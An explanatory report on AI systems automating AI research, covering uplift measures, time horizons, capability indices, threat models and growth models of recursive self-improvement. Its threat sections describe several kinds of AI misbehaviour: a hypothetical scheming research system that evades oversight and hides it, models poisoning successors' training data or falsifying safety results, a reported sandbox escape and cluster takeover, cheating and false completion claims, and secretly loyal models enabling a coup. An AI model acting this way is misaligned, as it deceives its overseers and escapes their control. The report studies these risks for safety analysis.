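# AI Research and Development as a Dangerous Capability: Threat Models, Thresholds and Evaluations

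## What does it mean for an AI system to speed up AI research?

Frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, test new models for abilities that could contribute to serious harm. The familiar examples are helping with biological weapons and cyber attacks. Many also test for the ability to do AI research, meaning all the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable. Company documents call this AI R&D, ML R&D (for machine learning) or AI self-improvement. The worry is that a model good at this work could help produce a better model, which could then help more, until development moves faster than people can check it.

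AI companies also want their systems to have this ability, unlike skill with pathogens. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in 2025 thought one was a few years off.

### How a new model comes about

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the big and expensive run, a cluster of specialised chips adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well. In post-training, the model attempts tasks, many of which are checked automatically (for example, by running tests on its code), and the training procedure reinforces whatever worked.

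Most of the research happens before and around these runs. Chan and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers come up with ideas and rank them, design and run experiments, and analyse the results, which suggest further ideas. Designing an experiment mostly means writing code and assembling data. Teams usually try a change on small models first, because a mistake in the large run is expensive.

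The cycle requires researchers' time, data and experiment compute, which is the computing power a company uses to test ideas rather than to do the final training run. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed AI researchers about what would limit progress if AI labour became abundant. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* lists compute for large experiments, real-world data collection, and the wait while experiments run. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some new algorithms work at large scale but fail at small scale.

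### One experiment, start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that her company's training data contains too many near-copies of the same web pages, and that removing them would let a model reach the same skill level with less computation.

An AI agent, a language model that can run commands and work through many steps, might also have suggested this idea. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. For now, a person still has to decide whether this idea deserves time on the cluster ahead of forty others.

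The agent can then do most of the coding. It writes the filter, builds several versions of the dataset and prepares the training scripts. Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) had expected this division of labour. They thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than generating ideas. By June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described engineers who set a goal and no longer need to specify the method.

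The next step is to run a dozen small training runs, some of which will crash. Anthropic gives one example, which it selected itself, of what its model Claude can do at this stage. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this work would have taken a person two to three days.

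Interpreting the results is harder to hand over to an AI agent. Suppose the filtered data helps the small models a little, except that one run got worse at programming. The agent will plot the curves and propose explanations, but it is harder to rely on it to judge whether the gain is real and will hold at a thousand times the scale. Anthropic tested this sort of judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions, chosen because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude Mythos Preview, its best model in April 2026, proposed a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. So the models catch a fair number of researchers' errors, but they are still some way short of having better judgement overall.

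If the result holds up at larger sizes, a person decides whether to use the filter in the pre-training run. Similarly, in post-training, agents can write many of the practice tasks, while people choose which skills the model should practise.

### Assistance, automation and acceleration

AI assists when a person does the work with its help. Uplift measures how much more the person or team achieves with that help than without it. Automation is a stronger condition, in which AI does an entire piece of research work without a person doing any of it. Acceleration is the resulting speedup in AI progress compared with what would have occurred without AI help, stated as a multiple of a named baseline rate.

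Researchers in the field use the word "automation" more loosely than this. Chan and colleagues apply it to any use of AI in the research cycle, even using a model to generate hypotheses. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, proposes a finer scale. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At 2, the AI assists and the human mostly directs the work. At 4, the AI completes most of the task under supervision, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement.

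A hypothetical example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose the data-filter experiment takes ten working days: two of coding, six of waiting for runs that occupy all of the team's compute, and two of deciding what to try and what the results mean. If an agent fully automates the coding and does it in minutes, the researcher's own labour falls from four days to two, an uplift of 2x. But the experiment still takes eight days, so the team completes only 1.25 times as many. Even if agents instantly did everything except the runs, six days would remain and the gain would stop at about 1.7x. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic says it has already run into this problem, with human code review as the new bottleneck.

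An agent can also speed up research without automating any of it. Suppose it never finishes anything alone, but helps a researcher drop bad ideas early, so that she learns something from twice as many of her runs and therefore learns twice as fast. Anthropic's present situation seems closer to this. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express, a November 2026 investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, traced much of the company's acceleration to people using models as research assistants. Earlier that year, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

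Even for one person, uplift depends on how it is measured. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day producing four documents and four pieces of code, at an hour each. AI then doubles her coding speed but doesn't speed up her writing. If she still splits her time evenly, she produces four documents and eight pieces of code. Her old day's output would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new day's output would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value is between these two figures, depending on how well extra code substitutes for documents. The measures differ more when the speed-up is larger. If each piece of code once took five hours and now takes one, METR's figures are 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones, and 124% in value.

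How much a given uplift in researcher productivity accelerates overall progress is disputed. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that doubling its overall progress through researcher productivity would require roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate and offers a guess that people working about 40 times as fast would yield much more than a doubling. In the ten-day example, shrinking four days of human work fortyfold gives a gain of only 1.6x, which appears to favour Anthropic's view. But the example holds the quality of the experiments fixed. A researcher with 40 times as long to think between runs would presumably choose better experiments, and the disagreement depends largely on how much better they would be.

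### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Anthropic uses the term only for the extreme case, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. An intelligence explosion is a loop strong enough that progress keeps getting faster by itself. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion if each generation of models adds less to progress than the one before, so that the effect fades.

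The classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good wrote that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats this passage as the source of the later idea of a singularity.

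Good's argument that a machine could design a better one doesn't show how long the next improvement would take or how much compute it would need. Growth models address whether returns hold up under those limits. Good also assumed a machine that outperforms people at everything. Current discussion starts from less capable systems, and Epoch AI notes that, on some definitions, an intelligence explosion could begin well before AI research is fully automated.

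### Dangerous capabilities, frameworks and thresholds

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so an impressive skill does not automatically qualify. The primer uses the term "gate" for the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible, and "ladder" for the skills, money and materials an actor already has, which AI can add to. A model that explains uranium enrichment leaves a novice far from the gate, because the novice still has no centrifuges, but it may help a state with a nuclear industry a good deal.

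AI research does not fit this picture well, because the actor is usually the developer itself and speeding up a laboratory is not in itself a harm. It is better understood as a capability that can help produce other dangerous capabilities.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each have one. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model. An evaluation is a test or set of tests that provides evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold.

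Thresholds generally describe what a model could bring about in the world, whereas evaluations measure performance on tasks, which may not predict real-world effects. CSIS reports an example from biology. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage work. Someone therefore has to judge what a test score implies about the ability described in the threshold. This is at least as hard for AI research, where projects are long and goals are vague.

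### How to read a time horizon

One measure of general progress that comes up often in this debate is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates an AI agent's time horizon. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, or uses an estimate where it lacks reliable timings. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits the results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The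 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task here might take an insider much less. A doubled horizon does not mean twice as much automation either, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more human labour to fix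 (METR, 2026).

The longest horizon estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The suite has only about 230 tasks, and METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the curve it fits lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

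### How to read a capabilities index

A capabilities index combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It is needed because individual benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. Once every new model scores near 100% on a test, the scores no longer show which model is better, and the harder test that replaces it reveals little about older models, which all score near zero.

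The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins 41 benchmarks into one scale, with a method borrowed from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and relates them by a formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. Epoch AI estimates the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, but different slopes. To climb from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without release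 dates or training compute. Models evaluated on several of the same benchmarks make it possible to place the results on a common scale.

Epoch AI sets the index's units by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Doubling the speed of progress on the index therefore means gaining twice as many points per year, but a point is not a fixed quantity of research or economic value. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, nonetheless proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations, including any that come from automated AI research. Anthropic computes its own version, AECI, but scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable because each scale depends on the models and benchmarks used to fit it.

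## Why would faster AI research be dangerous?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. IFP, a think tank that examined the letter in August, noted that it warned of serious risks from automating AI research without justifying the warning. A justification has to explain what further steps could lead from faster research to catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities might develop faster than the defences against them. AI systems with the wrong goals might corrupt the research they do. Someone might steal a model that can keep improving itself. Or one developer might get so far ahead that nobody could constrain it.

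### Why AI research multiplies other risks

A model that can do AI research could add to several risks at once by helping to produce successors that are better at virology, hacking and persuasion, whereas a model with expert knowledge of viruses adds to one. For this reason, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls automated AI research a "risk catalyst", which can make other problems worse or bring them on faster.

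IFP names two risks. Dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner, and people could have less oversight of the work that produces them. Either can occur without the other. Researchers who use AI assistants but still check everything might reach a dangerous capability early without losing oversight. A company that hands its research to agents but remains short of compute might lose oversight without going any faster.

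To show how much speed could matter, Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that a developer can match last year's performance with a third of the training compute. They then suppose that an AI system raises this to ninefold. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the developer would make two years' progress in one year. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling; a tripling would mean a 27-fold improvement a year. After two years, the ordinary pace would give a 9-fold gain and the faster pace an 81-fold gain. The calculation assumes that the faster pace lasts.

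Faster AI research multiplies the other risks of advanced AI, so its danger depends on how large those risks are. If advanced models couldn't do much harm and reliably did what their developers intended, getting them two years early would be fairly harmless. Anyone who doubts the risks from AI-assisted weapons or misaligned systems should therefore doubt the risk from faster research to about the same degree.

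### Dangerous capabilities before defences

Suppose that in twelve months a model will be able to break into the control systems of most power companies, and that the companies need nine months to secure them. They would finish with three months to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed, the model arrives after six months, three months before the companies finish.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a two-day expert workshop, calls this adaptation lag. It affects governments as well as engineers. In April 2025, when the paper was written, the American and British government institutes that test AI models did so only before public release and could not track what companies were using internally. Rapid gains inside a company could therefore take them by surprise.

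The lag would end in catastrophe only if the extra research speed produced skill in a dangerous field, the defence took longer than the time left, and somebody willing to do harm got access. There is fairly good evidence that general progress brings dangerous skills. IFP cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. It also describes the release of Claude Mythos as a significant jump in cyber capability. But faster research wouldn't necessarily improve all these skills at the same rate. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes that current algorithms improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. If so, hacking would probably advance faster than persuasion or hands-on biology, because a program can check whether an attack worked.

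The most doubtful assumption is that defenders stay slow. A model that finds security flaws can also help to fix them, and its developer can give defenders access before anyone else. Pachocki describes the present as a narrow window for using the best available models to secure critical systems. IFP claims only that some fields might favour the attacker. Biology is plausibly one of them, because new vaccines need trials and factories, which faster AI research does little to speed up. However, the attacker also has to do laboratory work, and in the trial that CSIS reported, AI did not significantly help non-experts to complete it. The danger seems clearest where the attack is purely digital and the defence depends on thousands of organisations that are slow to update their software.

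### Misaligned systems doing the research

An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended, and it is scheming if it pursues its misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a system starts scheming inside an AI company. The company gives the system the broad job of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, and the impressed developers give it more resources and autonomy. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objective. Getting around these obstacles helps it do its job, so training rewards it for doing so. Eventually it gets around them habitually and hides this from the developers, and by then it is helping to design its successor.

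Clymer and colleagues list ways such a system could undermine safety work. If it writes training data, it could slip dangerous knowledge or goals into the next model. If it runs safety experiments, it could falsify the results. If it grades other models, it could fail to report harmful behaviour. It could also divert experiment compute to its own projects, such as finding ways past the software that monitors it.

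All of this requires that people fail to notice. Review gets harder as agents produce more of the work. Stix and colleagues point out that a company will also want to use each better model as soon as it has one, which leaves little time to examine it. The tools for review may also be getting worse. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Newer models can do more without writing out any reasoning, and they are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write.

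People have not yet handed the research over to AI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says its staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

But agents have already misused the access developers gave them. According to IFP, in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an isolated test environment, took over a computing cluster at OpenAI and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki adds that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other things they had learned. He treats this as a failure to generalise from training, which is quite different from a plan to shape future models.

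A hidden goal could shape future models only if it survived from one model to the next, through training that people and other systems also influence. This is the most speculative step in the argument. But even if no system has a hidden goal, developers could still end up with an unsafe successor through mistakes that nobody catches.

### A stolen model that does research

A stolen model normally loses value quickly, because its developer builds something better within months and the thief lacks the researchers to keep up. But if the model can do AI research, Clymer and colleagues warn, attackers could use it to build more powerful systems without recruiting a skilled workforce. They also consider a model that copies itself out of the company, acquires resources and keeps improving, becoming dangerous only months or years later.

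A thief would have to get past the developer's security, and the stolen model would have to make real progress with little expert help. The biggest obstacle is probably compute, because stealing a model doesn't provide the chips to run experiments. If progress depends on large experiments, a criminal group with a few hundred chips would soon be stuck. Clymer and colleagues concede that rapid, cheap improvement through software alone may never happen.

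Compute is much less of an obstacle for a government with its own data centres. A government that stole a model might never overtake the original developer, who has the same model and perhaps more chips, but it only has to reach the level at which it can do great harm. It can also leave out whatever safeguards the developer would have added.

Clymer and colleagues note that the spread of powerful models might also help, by strengthening defences against misuse and preventing power from concentrating in a few hands. They still favour caution until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

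### One developer far ahead

When progress is faster, the same lead of a few months puts a developer much further ahead in ability. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a rival six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much training compute to match the leader's performance. At ninefold a year it needs 3 times as much, and at 27-fold about 5.2 times as much.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how the leaders of such a company, or officials with power over it, might use this advantage to take control of a country. Many researchers now need access to a company's best models to do their jobs. Once AI does those jobs, executives could restrict access to a handful of people. One of those people could order the AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to systems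 that an army buys. Doing this to a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult today because it takes a lot of technical labour, but if AI systems did all the work, there might be no colleagues to notice.

People outside the company might not notice either. Stix and colleagues point out that big advances have so far required visible hardware purchases, but a burst of progress from better software would not. It could happen entirely through internal deployment, before any customer saw the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most legal duties begin when a company releases a system externally, and that companies must disclose very little before then. But Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that most use the word "deploy" broadly enough that it could cover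 a company's own use.

Even a very large lead in AI falls far short of control of a state, and this gap is the most doubtful part of the coup scenario. Forethought assumes systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Its scenarios of loyal AI systems also require governments and armies to have given those systems important roles. Courts, soldiers and rival companies with similar models would all have to fail to stop the attempt. Forethought notes, however, that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene. It also says the risk is significantly higher with a single leading project than with several competing ones.

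A company could gain dangerous power without attempting a coup. IFP suggests that a company whose internal models are far better than anything the public can use could become very wealthy or gain a large advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. IFP calls this speculative, but it would require far fewer things to go wrong than a coup would.

Precautions against theft partly conflict with precautions against concentrated power. Restricting a model to a few trusted people makes it harder to steal but also gives those people exclusive use of it. Forethought therefore recommends security that even senior executives cannot bypass, and sharing the most powerful capabilities among several independent parties.

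### Could automated research make AI safer?

An AI system that can research how to make models more capable can presumably also research how to make them safe. If safety work speeds up as much as everything else, faster progress might not leave developers any less prepared. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for this. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

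The experiment covered ten kinds of model misbehaviour, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the problem in a small open model. An agent would read a shared literature survey, propose a method and write it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores and code. The agents weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the test questions.

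The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 60% to 80% would close half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine results from three to five benchmarks for each problem, so a method scored zero overall unless it improved every benchmark. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

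The agents made progress on all ten problems. The top method beat the original model every time on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had to submit an idea without testing or revising it, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Perhaps more informatively, 30 agent runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems like these, the agents didn't seem to need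 a person to choose a direction for them. The agents cost about $4 an hour, against the $150 paid to the researchers.

Chen and colleagues then had a somewhat weaker model work on a stronger one, which is closer to what would happen in a self-improvement loop. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and needed only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the audit covered the same ten problems that Sonnet was trying to fix, so the score is little evidence of how safely the model behaves in other ways.

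This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on safety problems that researchers already know how to measure. It is less clear whether AI can speed up work on other safety problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can reliably tell whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may disagree. Capability research mostly has crisp feedback, because a developer can train a model and see whether its benchmark scores rise. Safety researchers need to know whether a powerful model would behave badly when it had the chance, and nobody can safely run that experiment. They have to study weaker models and artificial situations, then judge what the results imply. So the same agents may well speed up capability research more than safety research. Chen and colleagues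 share this concern because some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and a researcher can't test hundreds of fixes for those in a weekend.

Bowkis and colleagues think that automated safety research could mislead a developer even if the agents aren't scheming. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that was caught, and the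 agents weren't trying very hard to evade the monitor.

A large amount of evidence doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose five safety tests each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. All five will miss the flaw about once in 3,000 cases if their errors are independent, but could miss it 20% of the time if they share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research by copies of one model is especially prone to shared blind spots, because the copies have the same training and weights.

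Developers also have to choose to use the agents for safety. Pachocki makes a strong case for continuing to build better models, arguing that the world will need them to secure infrastructure and stop dangerous AI systems. He also notes that safety and capability have often advanced together. But he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

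### Could society absorb faster progress?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform society through ordinary institutions, as electricity and the internet did. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. Inventing a method, building a product and getting people to use it are different stages that take different amounts of time. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption runs decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulations change slowly.

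They don't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan making this point and gives an example of how slowly people change their habits, even with a popular product. Sam Altman said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using its more advanced reasoning models on a given day.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people would still have years to adapt to a sudden burst of invention. Their argument is a good reply to the scenario in which secretly loyal AI systems take over an army, since the army would first have to put those systems in charge of its weapons. It is less reassuring about AI companies, which adopt their own tools very quickly. Fortune reports that several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle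 much of that work. A misaligned model could corrupt this research, or a thief could steal the model, before anyone outside the company had started using it.

Slow adoption can make cyber attacks more dangerous. Attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it, while a power company may take months to update its systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption therefore applies better to harms that require large institutions to cooperate than to harms that exploit their slowness.

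Faster progress could also bring large benefits. IFP mentions economic growth, scientific breakthroughs and new cures. Anthropic expects AI that can build itself to do enormous good for science and healthcare, but warns that it might make losing control more likely. If adoption is the bottleneck, though, it delays these benefits too. Hospitals that take ten years to adopt a medical tool won't treat patients much sooner because the model behind it arrived six months early. IFP suggests that if some kinds of automated AI research prove too risky, companies should move staff and compute from that research to safety work and to getting more use out of existing AI. This would sacrifice few benefits if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, but considerably more if they are wrong.

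## Could faster AI research feed on itself?

If AI doubles the speed of research, and the faster research produces a system that doubles the speed again, defenders have a quarter of the original time to prepare for each new model. Whether this can continue depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds research effort, but the easy improvements run out, so each further improvement takes more effort. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how these effects balance in ordinary technology, and researchers now apply it to AI.

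### A simple growth model

Let A be the level of AI software. If A doubles, a developer can do twice as much with the same chips, for example by running twice as many copies of an equally able model. Let R be research effort. The model relates them like this:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

λ (lambda) measures how well parallel effort adds up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort can achieve.

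While people do the research, R depends on hiring, and the growth rate of A falls if the number of staff stays constant. If AI does all the research, R grows along with A, because better software lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1. Over the long run, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

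If β is 1 and λ is 1.2, each doubling of A takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only about 7.7 times as long as the first (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + ... ≈ 7.7), or less than four years if the first took six months. If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and progress slows.

| λ (with β = 1) | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, in first-doubling times | Time for endless doublings |
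|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | never complete |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20.2 | never complete |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold. If the first doubling takes six months, all ten take just under three years at λ = 1.2 and about ten years at λ = 0.8. So even a loop that slows over time could improve software a great deal if it starts fast enough.

### Why the doublings can't go on forever

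In the 1.2 case, the twenty-first doubling would take about eleven days. Large training runs alone take longer, and a company has to test an improvement before building on it. However good the software, a given chip can presumably do only so much. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from Forethought, therefore models the distance to software's effective limits as well as r. It also includes the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research and the diminishing returns to parallel labour.

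Some kinds of software are much closer to their limits than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If kernels already reach 50% of the chip's possible speed, further work can at most double their speed.

This can produce what they call a growth spurt. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half the compute, with AI good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to almost nothing, the other would still use as much as before, so overall efficiency would only double. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

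An r above 1 therefore means that progress speeds up for some period. We can't infer from r alone how long that period lasts, but even a burst that ended after five doublings would improve software 32-fold.

### Estimates of r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the best-known estimates of how much progress additional research has produced in several kinds of software with a measurable record of improvement.

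| Kind of software | Estimated returns to research (r) |
|---|---|
| Computer chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little practice a system needs) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The chess figure is a single estimate and the others are 90% intervals. Only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1. None of these fields is language modelling, and people did nearly all of the research in them, so the table does not settle the question for AI.

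*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as a typical value of r from these estimates. It sets λ at 0.4, which makes β 0.32, and treats β as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten. The separate values matter because the ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. With λ = 1.25 and β = 1, infinitely many doublings would take about 6.3 times as long as the first doubling. With the *GATE* values, they would take about 18.5 times as long, even though r is the same. The earlier example used a λ of 1.2 to keep the arithmetic simple, but that is probably too high, since it implies that researchers working in parallel help one another more than they duplicate work. A realistic loop with r slightly above 1 would accelerate more gently than that example.

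In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all of that research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that it and Eth and Davidson's paper both draw heavily on the 2024 estimates, so the two papers are not fully independent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r for frontier AI itself. Like Stix and colleagues, they start from the estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They also assume that research effort triples each year, because the numbers of staff and chips have both grown at about that rate. Equal growth in effort and efficiency gives an r of 1, which is the borderline.

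This number depends heavily on the estimate of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency. Erdil and colleagues cite other estimates ranging from 1.5-fold, for small-scale pre-training, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. With research effort still tripling, the low figure would give an r of about 0.4 and the high one about 2.1. The method of dividing one growth rate by the other is also a problem. Erdil and colleagues warn that it overestimates returns in computer chess, probably by a lot. It may also overestimate them in AI.

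Everything so far assumes that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the stage before that, in which some tasks still need people. At that stage, better software both lets each chip do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, adding AI workers to the automated tasks helps less and less, so shrinking the human share becomes important. By design, the model leaves out a possible shortage of chips for experiments, which is the most common objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

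### Would the loop run out of compute?

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, but it doesn't give the company more chips. If every idea needs a large experiment, the new researchers will spend their time waiting for chips. People who expect a feedback loop reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose and design them more carefully and can learn from small ones.

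Economists would describe this as a disagreement about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiment compute, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company increases its compute per researcher by about σ%. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so a company can make up for scarce compute with enough labour. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much can be gained by adding more of the other.

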